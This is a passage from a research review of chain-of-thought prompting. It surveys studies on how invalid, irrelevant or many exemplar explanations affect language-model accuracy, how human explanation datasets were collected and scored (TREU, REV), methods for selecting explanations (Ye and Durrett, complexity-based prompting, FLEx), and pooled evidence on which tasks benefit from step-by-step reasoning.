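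| Numbers shuffled | Leah starts with 32 + 42 = 74, and 42 are left | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Wording shuffled | The eating comes first, then what Leah had | 25.8 | 32.1 |
| Both shuffled (no coherence) | They eat 32 + 42 = 74, and 32 are left | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Wording from another problem | Patricia's hair must reach 32 + 42 = 74 inches | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Random numbers | 19 + 31 = 50, then 50 − 29 = 21 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
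| Both replaced (no relevance) | Patricia's hair must reach 19 + 31 = 50 inches | 11.0 | 23.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, invalid explanations achieve "over 80-90%" of the performance of valid ones. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5% with invalid explanations and 48.5% with valid ones, a ratio of 81%. But it scored 15.4% with no explanations, so valid explanations added 33.1 points and invalid ones added 24.1, or 73% of that gain. Explanations without coherence kept 23% of the gain, and those without relevance did worse than exemplars with no explanations.

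The loss from invalid steps is too large to be chance. The valid and invalid prompts gave different results on 196 of the 800 problems. The valid prompt was right on 134 of these and the invalid one on the other 62. On Bamboogle the split was 14 to 6, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

Wang and colleagues then read the model's output and found that it looked the same after invalid exemplars as after valid ones. Even with invalid exemplars, nearly all the correct answers came from sound reasoning. The model had copied the form of the explanations but not their invalid logic. Its output contained 39.8% of the intermediate numbers in the official solutions after invalid exemplars, compared with 43.9% after valid ones.

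Irrelevance, by contrast, carried over into the output. The researchers read 20 outputs from the prompt with irrelevant explanations, and 15 were about something other than the question, often stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. Because the model was solving the wrong problem, it could score lower than it did with plain exemplars. Shuffled wording also carried over in 14 of 20 outputs.

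### What the invalid explanations got right

The arithmetic in the eight invalid GSM8K explanations is correct, and only the choice of what to add or subtract makes no sense. Each explanation proceeds step by step and ends with the exemplar's stated answer. That answer is right in seven of the eight, the exception being a problem about lost golf balls that ends with 37 instead of 33. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand because they found it difficult to generate them automatically. Their result therefore shows that text-davinci-002 tolerated carefully written, on-topic nonsense. It is weaker evidence about careless explanations, which can also go off topic or stop before the answer.

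Using random numbers changed the answers as well as the relevance of the explanations. All eight exemplars now gave wrong answers, including the chocolates exemplar, which ended in 21, so some of the damage in those two rows may come from the wrong answers. Taking only the wording from another problem kept the answers correct and still lowered the score by 15.7 points.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how much a stated answer can matter. Models were given a finished chain of thought for the question they had to answer. Those with 3 and 8 billion weights got 95% and 98.7% right when the steps were corrupt but the last line gave the correct answer. They got 40% and 35% right when the steps were correct but the last line was wrong. An exemplar's answer belongs to a different question, so the model can't simply copy it. Still, a trial that corrupts only the steps leaves an important part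 of the exemplar intact.

### How much depends on the model

Wang and colleagues repeated the trial on three other models. The last column shows what share of the gain over plain exemplars remained when the steps were invalid.

| GSM8K, % | Plain | Valid | Invalid steps | No coherence | No relevance | Gain kept with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 | 73% |
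| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 92% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 101% |

Damaging the explanations made no difference to Flan-PaLM's score. Google had trained this version of PaLM on explained arithmetic, so it could already solve such problems step by step. But it scored only 21.8% after exemplars without explanations. Something in the prompt had to trigger the reasoning, and an unrelated explanation about Patricia's hair did that as well as a correct one.

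text-davinci-003 falls between the two extremes. Random numbers alone cost it 7 points and wording from another problem less than 3, but the two together cost 38. Apparently the model kept to its question as long as either the numbers or the wording in the exemplars still matched theirs.

### Symbols, patterns and text

Three months earlier, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, had divided explanations into three parts. Symbols are the things the model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or athletes. Patterns are equations, or a sentence structure that recurs in every exemplar. Text is everything else. They mainly tested PaLM 62B, running each prompt with the exemplars in three different orders, and these are the averages:

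| Accuracy, % | GSM8K | Dates | Sports sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exemplars | 10.1 | 31.6 | 71.1 |
| Original explanations | 27.4 | 45.2 | 93.6 |
| Symbols: placeholders | 25.7 | 36.6 | 85.9 |
| Symbols: unusual values | 28.2 | 44.5 | 79.3 |
| Patterns: wrong | 24.4 | 42.9 | 48.5 |
| Patterns: removed | 21.5 | 36.1 | 79.2 |
| Patterns: nothing else left | 10.0 | 33.1 | 74.8 |
| Text: different people and things | 16.6 | – | 66.9 |
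| Text: unusual word order | 23.2 | 30.8 | 65.8 |

The placeholders for GSM8K were Greek letters, so Shawn started with α toys instead of 5. The unusual values were decimals for GSM8K, dates after the year 3000, and invented athletes doing things like juggling paper cups. The researchers created the unusual word order by rewriting the explanations in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "With 5 toys, Shawn started."

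To check whether differences could be due to chance, the paper used McNemar's test, which looks only at questions that one prompt got right and the other got wrong. Its p-value is roughly the probability of so uneven a split if the two prompts were equally good. On GSM8K, Greek letters (p = 0.32) and decimals (p = 0.39) caused no detectable loss, but changing the people and things did (p below 0.00001), as did Yoda's word order (p = 0.006). The paper describes the exact symbols as "mostly immaterial", but placeholders for dates lowered scores by almost 9 points (p = 0.001), and placeholders for athletes' names lowered them by nearly 8 (p below 0.00001).

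These p-values may be misleading because they appear to be averages of three tests, one for each order of the exemplars. In a fourth task, sorting a list of digits, exemplars with larger numbers raised accuracy from 61.9% to 81.5%, yet the paper reports p = 0.333333. Accuracy rose by about 30 points in two of the orders and by 0.2 in the third. Separate tests would give p-values close to 0, 0 and 1, which average to a third, so averaging can make a real effect look like chance. Wrong equations on GSM8K, such as 5 + 3 = 7, have a borderline p of 0.04, but accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points in all three orders, so the loss is probably real for PaLM 62B. It did not appear in larger models. Codex scored 65.5% with wrong equations and 65.6% with correct ones, and PaLM 540B scored 63.5% with wrong equations and 60.8% with correct ones.

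When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh changed the symbols in an explanation, they also changed them in the exemplar's question, so the explanation was still relevant. When they changed the people and things, they left the question unchanged, so an explanation about Teddy's cookies followed a question about Shawn's toys. The gain on GSM8K then shrank from 17.3 points to 6.5, although every number and equation was still correct. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they took the wording from another problem.

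On GSM8K, words without equations kept about two-thirds of the gain from full explanations, and equations without words kept none of it. LaMDA had also gained nothing from equations alone in the trials by Wei and colleagues. One test question was how many legs there are in a pet shop with 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. When the exemplars had full explanations, PaLM 62B counted four legs for each dog and cat and two for each bird, and answered 48. When they had only equations or only words, it added up the animals and answered 17.

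### When a wrong explanation is worse than none

The sports task, judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, is the exception to the idea that wrong explanations do little harm. In the original exemplars, the explanation names the athlete's sport, then the activity's sport, and the answer is "yes" if the two match. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh made the pattern wrong by replacing one of the sports, for instance basketball with soccer. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 48.5%, far below plain exemplars and no better than chance. (Other parts of the paper give 46.0% and 53.7% for the same test, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Larger models had similar drops, with Codex falling from 98.3% to 53.5% and PaLM 540B from 95.4% to 53.7%.

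A likely reason is that the explanation no longer led to the answer. An exemplar that puts the athlete in soccer and the activity in basketball but still answers "yes" suggests that a mismatch means "yes". The wrong explanations for GSM8K don't suggest a misleading rule like this, because their answers are numbers that differ from one problem to the next. The published version of the study, *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh, 2023), concluded that accurate exemplars matter to the extent that they convey what the task is. In sorting, for example, correctly ordered digits may have conveyed the task less clearly than larger numbers did.

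### Invalid logic on 23 harder tasks

Critics of these early trials objected that the tasks were few and fairly easy. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested Codex on all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, with roughly 200 to 250 questions each. They took three exemplars per task, with human-written explanations from earlier work, and made the logic in the explanations invalid while keeping the correct answers. In a date exemplar, they wrote that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. In a Boolean one, they wrote that "not not True" becomes "not True" because English does not permit multiple negatives.

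On average, Codex did best with valid explanations, slightly worse with invalid ones and worst with plain exemplars, but no kind of prompt did best on every task. The researchers published the averages only in charts and did not report a significance test, so the trial doesn't give a figure for how much bad logic lowers performance. They describe the reasoning as "completely illogical", but the Boolean explanation printed in the paper is mostly sound. It begins with the correct order of operations, uses its one false rule, about negatives, twice, and correctly concludes that "not True" is False.

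While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the human-written explanations for at least three of the tasks. One arithmetic explanation changes −41 to −61 halfway through a line and then gives −61 × −3 as 123, which is the correct product for −41. The people who wrote the explanations confirmed all three errors, though the exemplars still ended in the right answers.

### Why swapped explanations do more harm

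These results seem to conflict with the swapping experiments by He and colleagues and Dhaini and colleagues, in which accuracy usually fell when the researchers moved explanations to the wrong exemplars. Each explanation was as logical as before, and if models don't need valid logic, it is odd that moving the explanations would lower accuracy.

The kinds of damage differ in what they leave intact. An invalid explanation still addresses its own question and reaches the answer beside it, while a swapped explanation addresses a different question and often supports a different answer. In natural language inference, for example, an explanation of why two sentences contradict each other may appear beside the label for "follows from". The table lists the main cases.

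| Damage | About its own question? | Leads to the answer given? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid steps, GSM8K | Yes | Yes | 73% of the gain kept |
| Wording from another problem, GSM8K | Only the numbers | Yes | 53% of the gain kept |
| No relevance, GSM8K | No | Yes, but the answer is wrong | Worse than plain exemplars |
| Wrong sport, sports sentences | Yes | Apparently not | Worse than plain exemplars |
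| Swapped explanations | No | Often not | Usually lower accuracy |

The first three rows are for text-davinci-002 and the fourth is for PaLM 62B. Relevance explains most of the pattern but not the sports result, where accuracy fell sharply even though the explanations were relevant. An explanation seems to need both properties, especially when the task has only two or three possible answers and the model can learn a rule that links explanations to labels. This account combines results from different models and tasks, and no single trial has varied the two properties separately.

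It also has an exception in the 2026 trial by Dhaini and colleagues, where explanations of sarcasm improved accuracy on Boolean formulas despite failing on both counts. As with Flan-PaLM, they probably helped just by getting the models to reason before answering.

### Newer models and longer prompts

Most of these trials used models from 2022 and tests on which explanations had brought large gains. A model that reasons without any exemplars may gain nothing from them, so it makes little sense to measure how much of the gain remains after the explanations are damaged. In 2025, for instance, Cheng and colleagues found that noise in the exemplars mostly made no significant difference to Qwen2.5 models.

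However, the effect of damaged explanations may not show up in a short prompt. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested newer open models, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with up to 40 damaged exemplars instead of the usual handful. GPT-4 wrote the additional ones. In one version, the exemplars had false steps but correct answers. To make the steps false, the researchers swapped plus with minus and times with divide in GSM8K, and moved the dates by 30 days in date questions. The other version had correct steps but false answers.

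With four or five exemplars, false steps and false answers both made very little difference, as in 2022. With 40, false steps cut accuracy on GSM8K and dates by half, and false answers did almost as much harm. On coin flips, where the only answers are "yes" and "no", false steps did little harm, but false answers led the models to begin giving the opposite of the correct answer. The researchers' explanation is that a model given a few exemplars still relies on what it learned in training, while many exemplars can override it.

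The models also became less certain after false exemplars. Yang and colleagues recorded the probability of each word as a model wrote its answer, and it fluctuated more than after correct exemplars. But explanations from a different task did surprisingly little harm. When the exemplars were about sports or coin flips, the models still reasoned mathematically about GSM8K problems, and some of these prompts did nearly as well as those with mathematics exemplars. This fits the account above, because each explanation matched its own question and answer, and only the test question was about something else.

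Fine-tuning on false explanations also lowers accuracy, by 12 to 13 points in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) when half of the training explanations led to wrong answers. Someone who collects explanations for both prompting and training therefore can't assume that errors will do as little harm in training as they do in short prompts.

### Templates and the price of careful writing

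A keyword template such as AMPLIFY's takes its words from the question and includes the answer, the two properties that seem to matter. But it gives no steps from the question to the answer, which may be why it helped so little on GSM8K.

A template that includes steps is more promising. Wang and colleagues left out tasks such as joining the last letters of words because the human-written explanations for them were already formulaic, with almost no wording to vary. Every step but the last has the form "The last letter of X is Y", so a program could fill in such explanations as well as a person could. None of these researchers damaged an actual template explanation, so evidence of how well one tolerates wrong key words or missing parts has to come from elsewhere, such as the test of random key words by Bhan and colleagues.

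The results suggest that perfect logic in human-written explanations matters less than it seems to, at least in a prompt with a handful of exemplars. Replacing every valid chain with nonsense lowered scores by 3 points for text-davinci-003 and 9 points for text-davinci-002, and an occasional slip should do much less damage. Polished prose may not be worth paying for either. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh rewrote the explanations for dates and sports in fewer words, and PaLM 62B improved from 44.7% to 51.3% on dates and from 93.7% to 94.6% on sports.

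A writer's effort is better spent making sure each explanation addresses its own question, has its steps in order and ends with the given answer. A program can check some of this, such as whether the numbers in an explanation come from its question and whether the last result matches the answer. These checks would have caught the stray 6 in the chocolates problem. Checking the steps themselves becomes more important in prompts with dozens of exemplars. Yang and colleagues saw false steps halve accuracy in such prompts, which are also where paying people to write every explanation would cost the most.

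## Measuring and selecting good explanations

Researchers have called human-written explanations "high quality" because readers like them, because they make the answer easy to guess, or because they add information missing from the question. None of these qualities guarantees that an explanation will help in a prompt, where it accompanies one question and the model has to answer another. The most dependable way to pick good explanations has been to test them in the prompt. These tests suggest that the choice of explanations usually matters more than who wrote them.

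### Collecting and filtering human explanations

For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues recruited 6,325 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers saw two sentences and the correct label. They highlighted the words they thought decided the label, then wrote an explanation that used at least half of those words verbatim. They had to highlight words in both sentences for a contradiction, and only in the second sentence for a neutral pair. The web page rejected explanations shorter than three words and copies of either sentence.

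Formulaic text still got through, so the researchers listed the patterns they kept seeing. These are a few of them:

- Follows from: "[first sentence] implies [second sentence]"
- Neutral: "The fact that [first sentence] does not imply [second sentence]"
- Contradiction: "It can either be [first sentence] or [second sentence]"

A program filled in the patterns with each pair's own sentences and flagged any explanation that was fewer than ten edits away from a filled-in pattern. Workers rewrote the flagged 11%, so the dataset kept those pairs. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) later dropped every training pair whose explanation contained either sentence in full. That left about 532,000 of 549,000 pairs, so roughly 3% of the explanations still copied a full sentence after the first clean-up.

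Workers could also get past the filter by shortening the sentences. One sample explanation in the e-SNLI paper is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it," which is the first pattern with a few words missing. Such an explanation is correct but adds little to the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to guess the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.8% of the time. A stock phrase like "does not imply" would be enough for many of those guesses.

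The researchers graded a sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and estimated an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. For those pairs, workers often gave only one of the several reasons needed.

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, built CoS-E in a similar way for CommonsenseQA questions. Workers saw the correct answer, highlighted words in the question and wrote at least four words of explanation. The researchers deleted explanations such as "[answer] is the only option that is correct" and had workers redo them, but did not report how many. In the first version of the dataset, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer. For some questions, workers only ruled out the wrong choices.

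ECQA explains the same questions in more detail. Its creators collected a sentence about each of the five choices and combined them into one explanation, as Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*. These explanations average 64 tokens, compared with 9 in CoS-E for the five-choice version of the questions. Readers in an earlier study preferred the ECQA explanations.

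### Helping with the question being explained

Yao and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on readers' opinions, so they tested how much an explanation helps a model answer the question it explains. Write A(x, y) for a model's accuracy when x says whether its training questions came with explanations and y says the same for its test questions. Their score, called TREU, is

TREU = [A(with, with) − A(without, without)] + [A(without, with) − A(without, without)].

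The first bracket is the gain for a model trained to use explanations, and the second is the gain for a model trained without them. The table gives the results for T5-base, a small model from Google. In ComVE, the task is to identify which of two sentences goes against common sense.

| Dataset | A(without, without) | A(without, with) | A(with, with) | TREU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.591 |
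| CoS-E, five choices | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| CoS-E, three choices | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.878 | 0.133 |
| e-SNLI | 0.907 | 0.676 | 0.981 | −0.157 |
| ComVE | 0.880 | 0.527 | 0.949 | −0.284 |

The five datasets ranked in the same order with BART-base, a similar model. Yao and colleagues concluded that even the CoS-E explanations, which other researchers had called noisy, help a model trained on them. The e-SNLI explanations lowered the accuracy of models trained without explanations, especially on neutral pairs, where it fell by more than 40%. The researchers suspect that the many negations in those explanations caused the drop, but they did not test this. They advise annotators to avoid explaining by counterexample.

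All of these tests involved training a model, and none used a prompt containing examples with explanations. The second bracket is the closest to prompting, because the model receives an explanation it was not trained to use. But that explanation is about the test question itself, and its writer knew the answer. A score of 98.9% on ECQA mostly means that the explanations reveal the answer.

In Rajani and colleagues' tests, human-written explanations helped BERT much more when it also had them for the test questions. It got 63.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions right without explanations, 65.5% with explanations only during training, and 89.8% with explanations during both training and testing. A prompt is more like the second case, because the new question comes without an explanation. In Yao and colleagues' tests, T5 did worse in that case than with no explanations.

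The TREU ranking also doesn't match how the explanations performed in prompts. ECQA ranks at the top and e-SNLI near the bottom, yet in the 2026 trial by Dhaini and colleagues, human-written explanations slightly lowered accuracy on ECQA and barely changed it on e-SNLI. Two datasets with such small differences can't establish a pattern, but these results don't support using TREU to choose exemplars.

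### Information beyond the question and answer

An explanation can make the answer obvious just by repeating it. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) introduces a score that does not reward this repetition. It measures how much an explanation adds to a vacuous one, which only joins the question and its answer into one sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

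Chen and colleagues trained two copies of T5 to predict the answer y. One sees only the vacuous explanation b and gives the answer a probability p′(y | b). The other also sees the real explanation r and gives it p(y | r, b). The score for one explanation is

REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p′(y | b).

A positive score means the explanation made the answer more probable, zero means it made no difference, and a negative score means it made the answer less probable. One ECQA question asks how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. The human-written explanation, which defines a bark as the sharp cry of a dog, fox or seal, scores 2.11. With natural logarithms, that is about an eightfold increase in the probability of "bark". For instance, if the probability were 0.11 with the vacuous sentence, it would be 0.91 with the explanation, since ln(0.91 ÷ 0.11) = 2.11. The sentence "Bark is covering",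 which is about trees, scores −4.37 for the same question.

Human-written explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI score to the many explanations that follow a template such as "A implies B". The metric also leaves little room for a higher score on e-SNLI. A score can't exceed −log p′(y | b), and the vacuous explanation b already states the relation, as in "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." If the first model can infer the label from that sentence, even an excellent explanation will score close to zero.

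The researchers also scored explanations generated by a T5 model that was trained on the human-written ones and given the correct answer. These averaged 0.78 on ECQA, almost the same as the human-written explanations, and 0.41 on CoS-E, well above the human-written ones. Explanations written by people therefore did not necessarily add extra information.

REV scores matched human raters' judgments about which of four sources of ECQA explanations were most informative. But REV doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, so "Driveways are located in cars" scores 0.43 as an explanation of where to put a car near a house, almost as high as the 0.48 for the sensible human-written one. The scores don't track answer accuracy either. The chains of thought that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA wrote for CommonsenseQA averaged 0.92 and 0.99, although the models answered 77% and 59% of the questions correctly.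 Most chains supported whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong.

### Selecting explanations without labelled data

A more direct test of an explanation is to put it in a prompt and count correct answers. In *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Ye and Durrett (2023) first measured how much accuracy could improve if they changed only the explanations and kept the exemplars fixed. To get alternative explanations, they removed one exemplar at a time from a prompt with human-written explanations and had Codex explain it 40 times. They kept the original and up to eight new explanations that reached the right answer. Then they drew 16 random combinations, each with one explanation per exemplar.

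| Accuracy of Codex, % | Original human text | Average of 16 | Worst of 16 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.9 | 61.8 | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| ECQA | 74.9 | 76.1 | 72.7 | 78.6 |
| e-SNLI | 71.8 | 72.3 | 60.3 | 80.1 |
| StrategyQA | 74.0 | 73.8 | 69.8 | 76.5 |

On e-SNLI, the best and worst sets of explanations were almost 20 points apart, even though every explanation was for the same few exemplars and led to the right label. The best and worst of 16 sets would differ a little by chance even if all were equally good. The original human-written explanations did about as well as an average set.

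Finding the best set is hard because there are so many. Eight candidates for each of eight exemplars make 8⁸, or almost 17 million, combinations. Ye and Durrett narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They had 48 random combinations answer 256 questions that had no labels, and treated the most common answer to each question as correct.
2. They gave every explanation a cheap score on its own, using prompts with a single exemplar. One score counts how many of the 256 stand-in answers the prompt reproduces. The other measures how probable the prompt makes the explanations and answers of the other exemplars. Adding up these scores gives an estimate for any combination.
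3. They ran the combinations with the highest estimates on the 256 questions and kept the one that agreed most with the stand-in answers. Steps 2 and 3 together cost about as much as testing 50 combinations, on top of the 48 that step 1 needed.

| Accuracy of Codex, % | GSM8K | ECQA | e-SNLI | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instruction alone | 30.9 | 61.2 | 49.7 | 55.1 |
| Original human text | 62.6 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 71.3 |
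| Longest candidates | 61.8 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 68.3 |
| Candidates the model found most probable | 63.4 | 79.4 | 76.5 | 69.0 |
| Selected by trial | 66.0 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 71.6 |

Selecting explanations by trial raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points on three datasets and hardly at all on StrategyQA. The paper reports the gain for ECQA as 4.3 points in its text but 6 in its table. Choosing the longest explanations was worse than keeping the originals on all four datasets. On text-davinci-003, selection added 1.8 to 3.1 points.

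Ye and Durrett note that the selected explanations don't always look better to a reader. They suggest that some may do better because they work well with the others in the prompt, which no score for a single explanation could detect. Selection also helped less when the final answer was the most common one among 40 Codex outputs per question. Its advantage shrank to about 1 point on GSM8K and ECQA and 2.6 on e-SNLI.

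### Choosing exemplars with more steps

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) had earlier used a much simpler rule in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, choosing the eight GSM8K training problems whose written solutions had the most steps. These solutions averaged 9 steps, compared with 2.8 for randomly chosen problems and 3.4 for the exemplars Wei and colleagues wrote by hand.

| Accuracy on GSM8K, % | Written by Wei and colleagues | Random GSM8K solutions | Solutions with the most steps |
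|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 48.1 | 49.7 | 55.4 |
| Codex | 61.0 | 60.4 | 66.6 |

The last two columns both use solutions that crowd workers wrote for GSM8K and differ only in how those solutions were selected. Selection made a difference of about 6 points.

It is less clear that the number of steps was the reason. On 200 validation problems, eight exemplars of nine steps scored 58.5%, while 24 exemplars of three steps scored 51%, although both prompts had 72 steps in total. But eight exemplars chosen for length alone, with 59 steps in total, scored 57%, solving only three fewer problems than the nine-step exemplars. Ye and Durrett found that longer explanations of the same questions did not help Codex, so Fu and colleagues' gain may have come from the harder questions that needed long solutions.

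Choosing complex exemplars did not help smaller models. Flan-T5, with 11 billion weights, scored 21% with either random or complex exemplars. Selection has less room to help newer models, because those that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 generally did as well with a step-by-step instruction alone as with exemplars.

### FLEx: explaining a model's own mistakes

Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, also select explanations by trial, but theirs explain why a model went wrong. The final prompt contains no exemplars, only a short set of rules based on the explanations. The method has four steps:

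1. Run the model on training questions with a step-by-step instruction and collect its mistakes. Represent each mistake by the numbers inside the model after it has read the question and its own wrong response, then group similar mistakes. The study needed between 4 and 11 groups, depending on the model and the test.
2. Take the most central mistake in each group and have a person explain it. Give the model the question, its response and the explanation, and let it try again. If it still fails, the person rewrites the explanation, and after several failures moves on to another mistake from the group.
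3. Have GPT-4o mini turn the explanations that worked into 50 candidate summaries.
4. Pick one summary and put it in the prompt for every new question. It averages 162 tokens.

In one GSM8K problem that the model got wrong, a park has 88 dogs, 12 of which are running. Half of "them" are playing and a fourth are barking. The model took half and a fourth of the 12. With the human-written explanation, which used all 88 dogs instead, it got the right answer. Passing this check doesn't show that an explanation will help with other questions, since the writer can see the correct answer and point straight to it.

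Step 4 is meant to find the summary with the widest use. Adding text to a prompt shifts the numbers inside the model. For each mistake i, write fᵢ for the shift that the explanation causes and sᵢ for the shift that the summary causes. The summary's score is

J = Σᵢ wᵢ × cos(fᵢ, sᵢ),

where wᵢ is the share of all mistakes that belong to that group. The cosine is 1 when the two shifts point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a summary scores well if it affects the model much as the explanations did, above all for the most common kinds of mistake.

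Avsian and colleagues tested 11 models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 series, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. CounterBench contains questions about what would have happened in invented chains of cause and effect. ReasonIF measures whether a model's reasoning obeys an instruction about form, such as writing in capitals, not whether its answer is right. The table shows average gains over the step-by-step instruction alone.

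| Average over 11 models | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instruction, % | 61.5 | 76.9 | 54.8 |
| Vote of five outputs, points | +4.0 | +3.6 | +0.1 |
| One similar solved example, points | +5.6 | +3.2 | +8.1 |
| FLEx, points | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
| Errors that FLEx removed, % | 24.6 | 16.0 | 33.8 |

According to its abstract, FLEx removes up to 83% of the errors left by chain-of-thought prompting. That figure comes from one model, Qwen-32B, on ReasonIF, where errors fell from 65 to 11 out of 300. These were mistakes of form, which a written reminder can easily fix. The largest reduction on GSM8K was 54%, also for Qwen-32B. On average, FLEx improved results on GSM8K less than voting or a single solved example written by the model itself.

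To test the human explanations, Avsian and colleagues replaced them with unchecked ones written by GPT-4o mini. The average gain of about 7 points became a loss of about 4. The replacements differed in both who wrote them and whether anyone had checked them, so the result doesn't show that people write better explanations. Giving the summariser correct solutions instead of explanations produced an average loss of 0.7 points.

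The choice of summary also mattered. The summaries ranked highest in step 4 improved scores by about 7 points on average, the middle ones by 2.7 and the lowest not at all, though all came from the same human-written explanations. Choosing the mistakes at random instead of by group cut the gain to almost zero, but formatting probably explains some of that loss. On GSM8K, nearly all of the loss came from the two smallest Qwen models, one of which dropped from 24.8% to 1.4%. These models may have stopped using the required tags, and the scoring program counted any answer without them as wrong.

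### The choice or the author

Two of these studies allow a rough comparison between changing who writes the explanations and changing how they are selected. In the first two rows below, the writers are Wei and colleagues and the GSM8K crowd workers, and explanations are selected for having the most steps. The other rows compare the original human text with the average of the random combinations, which Codex mostly wrote, and then with the combination selected by trial.

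| Difference in accuracy, points | Different author | Different selection |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, text-davinci-002 (Fu and colleagues) | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| GSM8K, Codex (Fu and colleagues) | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| GSM8K, Codex (Ye and Durrett) | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| ECQA, Codex (Ye and Durrett) | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| e-SNLI, Codex (Ye and Durrett) | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| StrategyQA, Codex (Ye and Durrett) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Selection made the larger difference in every row, though barely on StrategyQA. The comparison is imperfect because the exemplar questions in Fu and colleagues' trial changed along with the explanations, and Codex imitated human examples when it wrote its candidates.

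The strongest evidence that it matters who writes an explanation is the 2023 trial by He and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's best explanations beat human-written ones on the same exemplars. But for every model tested, the gap between ChatGPT's two sets of explanations was larger than the gap between its best explanations and the human-written ones.

Some ways of selecting explanations help little or hurt. Dhaini and colleagues gained only about 1 point by picking the most faithful explanations, and Ye and Durrett found that picking the longest lowered accuracy. The larger gains came from testing explanations on questions or from changing the exemplars, as AMPLIFY did by using misjudged questions.

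A fair comparison of human-written and model-written explanations would use the same exemplars, collect several explanations per exemplar from each source, and select the best set from each by the same procedure. None of these studies did that. Human writers usually supplied one explanation per question, while the models could make dozens of attempts.

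## Pooled evidence on which tasks benefit

Even well-chosen explanations can't help much on a task that needs no reasoning. Studies that compare many tasks find that reasoning step by step brings large gains in mathematics and formal logic, small gains on almost all other tasks, and lower accuracy on a few kinds of task. Most of this evidence is about comparison C (reasoning before the answer versus answering directly), so it is less informative about what explained exemplars add.

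### A survey of 110 papers

The largest pooled study is *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), by Sprague, Yin and colleagues. They started with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language technology, and manually checked the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. They kept the 110 that compared it with direct answering on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. They excluded results that used voting, outside tools or models fine-tuned to write chains of thought. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories by description, without using the scores.

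Chains of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logical reasoning. Symbolic tasks are those a program could solve, such as sorting words or tracking coin flips. In the other 11 categories, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chains of thought and 56.1% without. Some tasks in these categories that did benefit contained a symbolic step. In each Moral Scenarios question, for example, the model has to judge two separate stories and combine its verdicts into one choice.

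When a paper reported several prompts, Sprague and colleagues used the best prompt with a chain of thought and the best without, whether or not those prompts contained exemplars. Their pooled figures therefore mix comparisons A and C.

The researchers also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. These main runs used no exemplars and measured comparison C. "Soft reasoning" covers tasks such as reading comprehension and solving murder mysteries.

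| Average over 14 models, % | Direct answer | Step-by-step instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

The last three rows cover 13 datasets and 182 pairings of a model with a dataset. The gain was statistically significant in 59 of these pairings, using a threshold made stricter to account for the number of tests. Twenty-six of the significant gains were on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, or its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

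### Equals signs

To find out which exam questions benefited, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and the models' reasoning. It did no better than checking whether the question or the reasoning contained an equals sign. The table averages their results over the 14 models.

| | MMLU | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with an equals sign | 10% | 42% |
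| Gain on those questions, points | about 21 | about 25 |
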